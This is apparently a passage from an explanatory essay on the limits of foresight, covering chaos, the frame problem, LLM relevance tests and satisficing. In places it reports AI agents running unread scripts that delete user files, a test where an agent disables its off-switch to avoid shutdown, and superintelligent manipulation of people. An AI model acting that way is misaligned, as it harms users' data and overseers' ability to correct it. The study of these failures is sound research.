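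Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute both the skill of the machine-learned models and their slow error growth to the absence of small, fast motions from the training data. A network trained on such data learns the average effect of these motions on the large ones without their rapidly growing errors. In a simplified mathematical system, networks trained on every scale of motion showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed the same trade-off. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, which made errors grow much faster.

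If this explanation is right, a machine-learned model's lack of a limit is weak evidence that the atmosphere has none. Two weeks still looks like a reasonable estimate of the limit for day-by-day weather forecasts, although some physics-based simulations cited by Vonich and Hakim extend it to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Forecasts can also still improve before they reach that limit. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large-scale starting state often limit regional forecasts, and Selz and Craig estimate that Lorenz's mechanism becomes dominant only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size.

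### Does chaos cap intelligence?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits prediction even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power and memory. Such a reasoner is still subject to the laws of physics, and some uncertainty about the present always remains because instruments have finite precision, theories are approximate, outside forces intrude, and atoms are subject to thermal and quantum noise. Chaos amplifies this uncertainty until it affects things people care about. Past a certain time, no amount of intelligence gives a reliable forecast, and some tasks have a "low ceiling" on performance that even an unlimited reasoner cannot exceed.

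Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and the whole human brain may too, though this is unsettled. If it does, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how a person will respond to what it shows them, which would make the person harder to manipulate.

This argument defeats the claim that an advanced reasoner could foresee everything an action will lead to. It is much weaker as an argument about how much better than people such a reasoner could be. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that the essay conflates the two questions, since a machine could far outperform humans without being omniscient.

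Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system can stay predictable after its exact course no longer is. A forecaster who has no idea whether it will rain on a given day next October may still know quite well how often it rains in October. Slowly changing parts of the weather can also be predicted further ahead than a single day's weather. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only these slow components. It did about as well as the leading European physics-based forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

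Choosing an action by expected utility requires only probabilities. The cup's owner doesn't need to know who will use the recycling bin this afternoon if she knows how often people spoil a load. But Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started. In those cases it may be impossible to work out even the probabilities.

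Better sensors also extend forecasts, but only up to a point. Under ordinary chaos, as Heninger and Johnson note, the extra forecasting time grows with the logarithm of the improvement in measurement, and Lorenz's mechanism eventually stops that growth. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

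A more serious objection is that an agent can both predict and act. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that people cope with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. They also noted that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is easy and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table. Others suggested that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

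An agent that can make corrections can also replace a long forecast with many short ones. Suppose an error doubles every two days and the agent can tolerate an error up to eight times its starting size. A forecast then fails after six days. If the agent measures the system again every four days and pushes it back on course, the error never exceeds four times its starting size, and the agent can continue this way for years without forecasting more than six days ahead.

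Correcting course works only as long as the agent can keep observing and intervening. One commenter noted that a chaotic system stops following the intended course once the controller loses contact with it. Another pointed out that other agents may push back, or may base their decisions on random numbers so that nobody can steer them. Correction also comes too late for an act that cannot be undone.

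An agent that steers events well makes a few chosen outcomes predictable but leaves most of the side effects as hard to trace as before. For example, a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees all winter, but nobody can work out how the warm air leaving the building will affect the weather in March.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

Laplace's intelligence seemed to observe the universe from outside, but a real reasoner is part of the universe it would have to predict. This creates a difficulty even without chaos or measurement error.

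David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved a general version of this in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). His proof covers any device that is inside a universe, can be set up with a question, and ends in a state meaning "yes" or "no". No such device can infer everything. For example, it cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" A "yes" is wrong because the device did not answer "no", and a "no" is wrong because it did. The proof makes no assumption about the laws of physics or the device's computing power.

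Wolpert also showed that at most one of two devices can infer everything about the other's answers, provided that each can be asked any question regardless of what the other is asked. Suppose we ask device A whether device B will answer "no", and ask B whether A will answer "yes". A is right only if the two answers differ, and B is right only if they are the same, so at least one device must be wrong.

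These results rule out an infallible predictor of everything in the universe that contains it. They do little to limit useful prediction, because the questions in the proofs are contrived and a second device might answer the question that the first cannot. Wolpert's theorem gives no reason to expect that a reasoner would fail to predict where a comet will be or whether a bridge will hold.

Predictions about people cause more practical trouble, because people may learn of them and react. Suppose a candidate would win 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50, because some supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 55, she gets 52.5 and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes about 53.3 instead, she loses about 1.7 points and the forecast is right.

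In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast that stays correct after people react to it exists whenever the result changes continuously with the forecast. The forecaster still has to know how voters will react, which may be harder than counting their present intentions. If reactions change abruptly, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Someone determined to use a different bin from the one forecast will falsify any definite forecast she reads, although an observer who keeps quiet might predict her perfectly.

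Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. If depositors trust a forecaster who announces that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas the forecaster could have kept the bank open by announcing that it was safe. Since either announcement would come true, the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy and has to consider which outcome is better. An influential reasoner therefore has to treat its published predictions as actions with consequences.

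### Life outcomes and world politics

For most social outcomes, nobody has an equation for how errors grow, so the evidence of predictability comes from how well people and statistical methods predict those outcomes.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, is an unusually careful test. Researchers gave 160 teams data from a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The data included nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The teams then predicted six outcomes for families whose results they had not seen. These were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken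 part in job training.

A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 meant that squared errors were a fifth smaller than those from predicting the average, so the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller. A simple regression with four predictors did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' methods also tended to fail on the same families, which suggests that a better algorithm using the same data would not have helped much.

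For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades and found that simple extrapolation often beat them. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years out. It also describes a later tournament in which the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead.

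How fast accuracy declines also depends on the subject. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. They had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

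None of these results shows that the outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Scores may be low because the data left out something important, such as a teacher, an illness or an event between the ages of nine and 15, or because about 2,100 families are too few to learn from when each has nearly 13,000 variables. Errors in recording the outcome also lower the score. If a fifth of the variation in reported grades is reporting error that the data cannot predict, even an ideal forecaster could not score above 0.8. The best score in the Challenge is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for how predictable these lives are.

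Weather forecasting shows that the record of one method can be a poor guide to what is predictable. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that predicting the weather from past records alone would require about $10^{30}$ years of data. Today's neural networks do it well with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would have to find a past state closely matching the present one, which neural networks don't do. It would be stronger evidence of unpredictability if nearly identical starting points led to different results, as they do in repeated runs of weather models. Researchers cannot rerun a childhood, so it remains unclear how much better a forecaster with more data could do.

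## How can a reasoner tell which consequences are relevant?

Most consequences of an action don't matter to the reasoner choosing it. Carrying a cup to the bin stirs the air and wears the floor slightly, but predicting both effects perfectly would gain the reasoner nothing. Considering only the consequences that matter would save a great deal of work, but only if the reasoner can identify them without first working out all the others.

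In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a story about three robots. Each needs to get its spare battery out of a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room, and the bomb comes too. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon but never worked out that moving the wagon would also move the bomb.

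The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. When the designers shout at it to do something, it replies from outside the room that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications", and the bomb explodes again.

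R1 shows that an agent can have a fact in memory and still fail to use it. R1D1 deduces correctly, but even a faster processor would not let it finish, because any set of facts has infinitely many logical consequences, nearly all of them useless. R2D1 has to derive each implication before labeling it relevant or irrelevant, so the sorting takes at least as long as R1D1's deductions. To act in time, a robot must ignore most implications without first checking that each one is safe to ignore.

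People seem to tell easily which consequences are relevant. Dennett gives the example of making himself a midnight snack. He relies on knowing, for instance, that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, but he isn't aware of consulting such facts. Yet he would behave differently if someone told him that the turkey was poisoned or that the knife was too fragile to spread mayonnaise, so his plan must somehow be sensitive to a vast amount of information that he never consciously reviews.

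### Describing what stays the same

The term "frame problem" comes from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who in 1969 were trying to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains their difficulty using a red object in a house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A programmer might write two rules:

- After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
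- After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

If an object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, anyone would conclude that it ends up blue and in the garden. But rules that state only what each action changes imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer can add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object leaves its colour alone and painting it leaves its position alone. Since most actions leave most properties alone, *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *MN* such statements. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

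A default rule would be much shorter than a list of everything an action leaves unchanged. One such rule, the "common sense law of inertia", is the assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. For example, we assume that moving an object does not change its color, but we drop that conclusion if we learn that someone moved it into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

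These logics gave odd results at first. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. Assuming as little change as possible allows the expected outcome, in which the victim dies, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives.

Raymond Reiter's later method handles such cases with one statement for each property, instead of one for each pair of an action and a property. For example, an object's colour after any action is the new colour if the action was painting it, and otherwise the colour it had before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is now "more-or-less solved". But the programmer who writes the statement has to know everything that can change an object's colour. If the programmer forgets about pots of paint,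 the robot will draw a false conclusion even though its logic is valid.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that most things stay the same when someone acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off changes every particle in the universe. Logicians can state this change in one line, so it isn't a problem for their methods, but it shows that the number of things an action changes depends on which properties we count. The phrase "all the consequences of an action" is similarly indefinite until someone chooses a vocabulary for describing them.

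### When to stop thinking

A robot with good axioms may still be too slow. Suppose it takes a teacup from a cupboard, and its memory contains the cup's location, the room temperature, the colour of the teapot and an enormous number of other facts. It can't check them all every time it moves an arm. Most symbolic AI programs use some form of what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to update the facts that the action is known to affect and leave the rest unchanged without checking them. Planners that use the STRIPS language work this way.

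The strategy would have saved R1D1 a lot of time, but it can lead to R1's mistake. The robot in the kitchen updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot may still believe the spoon is in the cupboard.

After acting, a robot needs to know when it has revised enough of its beliefs. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". It is the epistemological frame problem, and updating the beliefs faster does not solve it. The robot could consider only the relevant consequences, but which ones are relevant depends on what it is doing. If it takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed.

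A programmer could give a robot rules about which facts matter in which context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context. The philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress. The robot might recognise tea-making by the boiling kettle and the guests at the table. But to notice those features instead of the wallpaper, it must already judge them relevant, and that judgement depends on a wider context, which it also has to recognise. A defender of rules can reply that the regress ends at contexts simple enough to recognise directly. Critics answer that programs built this way have succeeded only in narrow settings such as chess, where the programmer knows in advance everything that could matter.

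Fodor argued that outside such settings, anything could turn out to be relevant. For example, the date seems to have no bearing on which cup to use, unless today is the anniversary of its owner's death. A program will sometimes miss a relevant fact if it searches only a fixed part of its memory, but searching all of it will take too long. Fodor saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining computationally how people form beliefs.

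The second half of this dilemma is too simple, because a process can draw on a huge store of information without reading through it. Search engines index pages in advance, so they can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second. However, a search engine's user has already chosen the search terms, whereas a reasoner would have to work out for itself that bananas and mandolins bear on its problem.

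McDermott replied to the philosophers that people make mistakes too. Novice chess players overlook consequences of their moves even though they have all the information needed to work them out. On this view, a robot with limited computing power can reasonably consider what it has time for and sometimes get things wrong. Theories of bounded rationality are attempts to specify how it should decide what to consider, for example by comparing the expected benefit of more thought with the time and computation required. Fodor answered that human limitations may justify having a boundary on what a robot considers but don't determine where to draw it. For example, a robot has such a boundary whether it ignores the colour of the walls or the bomb.

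Fodor is right that our mistakes don't explain our successes, and most people would notice the bomb. But his dilemma rules out only a program that must never miss anything relevant, and people don't meet that standard. Neither Fodor nor McDermott offers much support for a reasoner that weighs every consequence. McDermott's defence applies to reasoners that overlook things, and if Fodor's argument is correct, any program that finishes in time will overlook things too.

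### Do learned systems have a frame problem?

The robots in these arguments reason from stored sentences. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, have no such database. They avoid the technical problem because nobody has to write frame axioms for them. Dreyfus hoped that AI based on Martin Heidegger's account of skilled everyday activity would avoid the whole problem. In a passage quoted in Physics World, he claimed that this approach "shows why it doesn't occur". He was less satisfied with Rodney Brooks's robots, which reacted directly to their surroundings, because they responded to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant.

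Some weak evidence suggests that language models can solve the problem of relevance. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave models ten facts about a city, such as that mimosas were in bloom and that an apartment building could collapse at any moment. The models had to say which facts affected the route to the library, then revise the route after learning that a path had closed. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60 over five attempts. The evidence is weak because Oka used a single scenario and another language model marked the answers. The task also listed every fact to consider and told the models to sort them, which removes most of what Dreyfus and Fodor thought was difficult.

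Models do worse when nobody tells them there is something to look for. In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get their car washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models reliably gave the right answer, which is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) calls this "a clean modern example" of the frame problem. The question leaves out where the car is, but people immediately infer that it is at home.

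A model that answers "drive" may favour driving regardless of the question. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, such as putting a lamp in place of a couch that is too heavy to carry. They tested ten models on both versions. When the requirement applied, the five best models missed it in at most 4 per cent of trials. But when it didn't apply, the ten models acted as if it did in 12 to 39 per cent of trials, compared with about 10 per cent for human raters. The models had particular trouble when an object had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash, missing this requirement in 27 per cent of trials.

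In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models preferred walking. The distance should make no difference, because the car has to be there to be washed. Yet in every model the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the models towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and six of the seven didn't switch to driving until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The models balanced this need against other considerations, although it settles the question by itself.

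Sometimes a reasoner, like R1, has the relevant information but doesn't apply it to the plan. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that could not succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that invited calculation. The best model identified the problem and refused to go ahead 55 per cent of the time. Everyday performance is probably better, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a model had already failed. In 44 per cent of cases, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem and went along with the request anyway. When asked about the relevant fact outside the original task, models could often supply it.

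Wu and colleagues report that short additional instructions greatly reduced the failures. However, every request in their test contains a trap, so an instruction that made a model treat every request as a trap would also do well. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models, using both versions of each question, and only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved the model's ability to tell the versions apart. Another instruction, to imagine that the most obvious object or place was unavailable, made one model apply requirements that were absent 31 percentage points more often. Instructions can also lose their effect when surrounded by other text. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's study, a structured instruction that always worked in a 10-line prompt worked at most 30 per cent of the time in a 60-line one.

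Overlooking a side effect is more serious when a model can act. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents that operate a computer to run a script that would tidy a folder. Agents often chose one of two scripts by its name and ran it without reading it, deleting all the files. Across 90 tasks designed to provoke errors of this general kind, nine models available in 2025 carried out the undesirable action 41 per cent of the time on average.

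Learned systems therefore seem to face the epistemological problem too, but not in a form that supports Fodor's more pessimistic conclusion. The best model in Li and colleagues' paired test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, distinguished the two versions about as well as the human raters did, although no programmer had told it what counts as relevant. The test used short questions with two possible answers, so a model that does well on it might still miss what matters in a long plan.

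### Avoiding side effects without listing them

An agent might be able to avoid harmful side effects without identifying each one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. The idea is that breaking an expensive machine interferes with many goals at once, probably including whatever the designers wanted but forgot to specify. The agent maximises an adjusted reward:

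$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \bigl|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R* is the reward for the assigned task when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* and then pursued another goal *i* as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious.

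In an invented example, suppose there are two other goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. A short cut through a vase earns a reward of 1 but lowers the value of one goal to 4, so the penalty is the loss of 6 divided by the total of 20, or 0.3. Going round the vase earns 0.9 and lowers that value only to 9.5, for a penalty of 0.025. With $\lambda = 1$, the short cut scores 0.7 and the detour 0.875, so the robot takes the detour. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals worked and that as few as five could be enough.

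The method can miss delayed effects because it compares acting now with doing nothing for just one step. In one test, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only other goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch now barely changes the agent's chances of staying on, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. With Turner and colleagues' discount rate, the penalty before scaling is 1, but it would be 250 if the action were compared with an actual shutdown. A learning agent using the one-step formula failed this test. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps of inaction instead, but the agent would then have to predict more of the consequences that the method was supposed to save it from listing.

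Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, describe side effects as a version of the frame problem. They tested the method in a much larger and more chaotic game, using a single additional goal. In one task the agent earned 11 per cent more reward and caused 61 per cent fewer side effects than an agent without the penalty. In another it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and when $\lambda$ was too large it stopped moving. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the calculated values with scores from any available evaluator and adjust $\lambda$ according to how often harm occurs.

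## What did bounded rationality put in place of weighing everything?

Robert Merton's 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* proposes several reasons why people who act with a purpose often bring about things they never intended. They may not know enough to predict what will follow, or they may make a mistake, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may also want one result so badly that they don't consider the others, which Merton, an American sociologist, called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Strong values can have a similar effect, because someone who regards an act as a duty may not ask what it leads to. A public prediction can also change what people do. Merton suggested that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent that misery.

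More knowledge would remove only some of these causes. Merton also pointed out that predicting consequences takes time and energy that people need for other things, and that an economy made up entirely of social engineers would be no more practicable than one made up entirely of laundrymen. Overlooking a consequence is therefore not always a mistake, but Merton did not work out how much foresight would be enough.

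### Simon's alternative

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, based a theory of choice on limited foresight. His *Administrative Behavior* (1947), quoted in Simonsen's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), gives three ways in which people fall short of full rationality. Their knowledge of consequences is always fragmentary. They can only imperfectly imagine how much they will value an outcome they have not yet experienced. And they think of "only a very few" of the actions they could take. In terms of the formula for *V(h)*, real people have poor estimates of *P* and *r* and a short list of actions.

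Simon later illustrated how hard it is to value an unfamiliar outcome with the example of someone who doesn't know how much he likes cheese until he has eaten some. He would learn more from tasting it than from any amount of calculation.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a way to choose without full knowledge. The chooser considers only some of the available options and has a rough idea of the outcomes each might lead to. At first he may have to admit that almost anything could happen. He scores each outcome 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't, instead of giving it a precise utility. The dividing line is his *aspiration level*. Someone selling a house, for example, might count any price over $15,000 as satisfactory.

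He then works backward from what he wants. He thinks of some satisfactory outcomes, looks for an option that seems likely to produce them, and investigates that option more closely. If all its possible outcomes turn out to be satisfactory, he takes it and stops searching. Otherwise, he tries another. Simon soon named this method "satisficing".

Simon thought that chess players often choose a move by thinking of clearly won positions ten moves ahead, picking a move that might lead to one, and checking the opponent's possible replies. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about $10^{24}$ variations, but Simon had to examine fewer than 100 when he tried this method on two middle-game positions. Two positions are not much evidence, and the method depends on players being able to recognise a good share of the winning positions as winning, which they can do in chess.

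When no option is satisfactory, the aspiration level in Simon's model falls, and it rises again when satisfactory options are easy to find. The chooser can also look for more options. Simon noticed this when he gave students and friends a problem devised by Franco Modigliani about a hot-dog stand, in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin and nobody could compute the probability of each. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options allowed and kept trying to invent safer ones.

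Satisficing also works when an outcome has several kinds of value. Someone comparing two jobs can set a separate minimum for salary, climate and prestige, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. In a group decision, each member can have a minimum. Hare's archangel would have to compare the strength of everyone's preferences, whereas a group that satisfices only has to check whether an option meets each person's minimum. If no option met them all, the group would still need to decide whose minimum to lower.

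Satisficing can lead someone to pass over an option with higher expected utility, as the cup example shows. Suppose the woman is satisfied with any outcome no worse than 0. She rejects the recycling bin because the cup might spoil a load, which has a utility of −20. General waste is certain to give 0, so she chooses it and stops looking. Carrying the cup to her office has an expected utility of 4, but she would reject this too, because there might be no special bin there, which would leave her with −1. Simon's rule in this form spares her from estimating probabilities, but it rules out any option with even a small chance of an unsatisfactory outcome, however good its other outcomes are.

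There is some evidence that businesses satisfice. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) analysed the prices set by 628 used-car dealers and found that 97 per cent used some form of satisficing. Most first priced a car in the middle of the range for comparable cars, then cut the price by about 3 per cent if it had not sold after 24 days. Two similar cars at the same dealership could therefore have quite different prices if one had arrived earlier.

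Satisficing reduces the number of options a chooser has to examine, but not the number of outcomes each option might have. Before taking an option, the chooser is supposed to know that all its possible outcomes are satisfactory, but a real act has too many to check. In a later edition of *Administrative Behavior*, which Simonsen quotes, Simon answers that people choose using a greatly simplified picture of the world that includes only the few factors they consider most relevant. Whether they choose well then depends on what the picture leaves out.

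### Small worlds

Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture describes two ways of coping with a world too complicated to optimise. People can either look for a satisfactory solution in a fairly realistic picture of the world or find the best solution in a simplified picture. Simon thought neither was better in general.

The statistician Leonard Savage had already examined the simplified picture in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He is best known for showing that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. He used two proverbs to illustrate why this theory is difficult to apply. One of them, "Look before you leap", taken to its extreme, would require a person to consider in full detail every possible policy for the rest of their life and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it, and even planning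 a picnic this way would be beyond us.

The other proverb is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage understood this as advice to divide life into separate problems and, in each one, to confine attention to a "small world", small enough that looking before leaping becomes possible. Someone using a small world treats many different states as one and ignores the uncertainty in what follows. In one of Savage's examples, a man named Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Owning the convertible might bring sunny drives, a leaking roof or an accident, but the usual analysis treats each of the three choices as having a single definite result.

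Leaving this uncertainty out can distort the analysis even when Jones is consistent. Suppose he can enter one of two draws, one that gives him the convertible if the summer is dry and one that does so if it is wet. He thinks the two kinds of summer equally likely, but he would enjoy the car three times as much in a dry one, so he prefers the first draw. An analyst who assumes the convertible is equally valuable to him in either summer could conclude that Jones thinks a dry summer three times as likely as a wet one. Savage recognised that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. He thought this unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but admitted that he had no good test for it.

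He had no rule for choosing a small world either, and suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience that nobody could fully reduce to principles. It is still unclear when a small world is an adequate substitute for the large one. Anyone who could analyse the problem in the large world to check whether the answer changes wouldn't need the small world. Dennett's robot R2D1 had the same problem when it worked out each implication to decide whether to ignore it.

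A planner can partly check a simplified picture by adding one neglected factor at a time and seeing whether the best choice changes. If she adds ten and it never does, she has some reason to trust the simpler picture, though the eleventh might still change the choice.

### Is satisficing only optimising with search costs?

Many economists accept that people stop at a good enough option but deny that this is an alternative to optimising. Searching takes resources, so it can be optimal to stop before finding the best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this view to George Stigler's 1961 work on search and says it is still common in economics. According to Kenneth Arrow, boundedly rational people are maximisers once we take all their constraints into account.

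Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time. Each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each costs her 0.02 to obtain, and an offer she refuses does not come back. What standard should she set? If she can already get *r*, waiting for one more offer improves her result by an average of

$$\int_r^1 (x-r)\,dx = \frac{(1-r)^2}{2}$$

She should keep searching as long as the expected gain from one more offer exceeds its cost of 0.02, which means accepting the first offer above *r* = 0.8. One offer in five is above 0.8, so she will need five offers on average, at a total cost of 0.10. The offer she accepts will average 0.9, leaving her with 0.8 after costs. A standard of 0.5 would leave her with only 0.71, because she would often sell too cheaply, and a standard of 0.9 would leave her with 0.75, because she would spend too much on waiting.

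This seller behaves exactly as a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 would. If all satisficing were like this, Simon's theory would add nothing to the economics of search.

Simon had anticipated the argument in the appendix to his 1955 paper, which works out the best acceptance price for someone selling a house. It shows that this price equals what she can expect to get if she refuses today's offers and sets her later prices optimally. The 0.8 in the example is likewise both the seller's standard and the amount she can expect from continuing. But Simon wrote that she needs "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of all later offers to calculate the acceptance price. A seller without this information would start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust.

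In the example, the result depends heavily on whether the seller has the distribution right. If offers actually range from 0 to 0.5, a seller who insists on 0.8 will never sell and will pay 0.02 for each offer indefinitely. A seller who starts at 0.8 but lowers her standard by 0.1 after every three refusals wastes 0.24 on twelve offers that cannot satisfy her, but she then has a chance of selling and ends up about 0.11 ahead on average. Someone who knew the true range could expect about 0.36. If offers do range from 0 to 1, as she originally assumed, the falling standard gets her about 0.78, compared with 0.8 for the optimal standard, so she gives up very little to avoid the risk of an unlimited loss.

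A defender of optimising can reply that the seller should include her uncertainty about the distribution in the calculation and revise it after each offer. This is a sensible ideal, but it gives her a harder problem, because she has to assign a probability to every distribution she thinks possible. The solution may even be to lower her standard as disappointing offers come in, which Simon's seller does without calculating. Solving the harder problem also takes time and effort, and trying to include these in the calculation leads to a regress of decisions about how to decide.

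Savage raised a related difficulty in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π. The digit follows from what she already knows, so his theory requires her to compute it, even if the computation costs more than she could win. Savage wanted to allow for the cost of thinking but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

We can always describe satisficing as maximising a quantity that equals 1 for satisfactory options and 0 for the rest. But this only renames what the satisficer does, and doesn't explain how he set the standard or what he had to know to apply it. The search-cost argument can show that a particular standard is too high or too low given certain facts about the world. A person who doesn't have those facts still needs a way to choose, and Simon's theory provides one.

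### When ignoring information helps

At first Simon saw satisficing as a poor approximation to maximising, suited to people who "have not the wits to maximize". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues make the stronger claim that simple rules, which they call fast-and-frugal heuristics, can give better predictions than methods that use all the available information.

One such rule is take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, and has a list of clues such as whether a city is a national capital or has a major football team. She starts with the clue that has been most reliable. If it favours one city, she chooses that city and ignores the remaining clues. If it doesn't, she moves on to the next clue.

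Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight, on 20 real data sets. On the data used to fit the two methods, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new data, regression fell to 68 per cent and take-the-best only to 71, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

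To explain such results, Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton (2009) divide the average squared error of a prediction method into parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they change with the data the method learned from. Noise is variation that no method can predict. A flexible method usually has little bias but high variance, because it fits accidental features of its data as well as real ones. Ignoring information tends to increase bias and reduce variance, so the total error may rise or fall.

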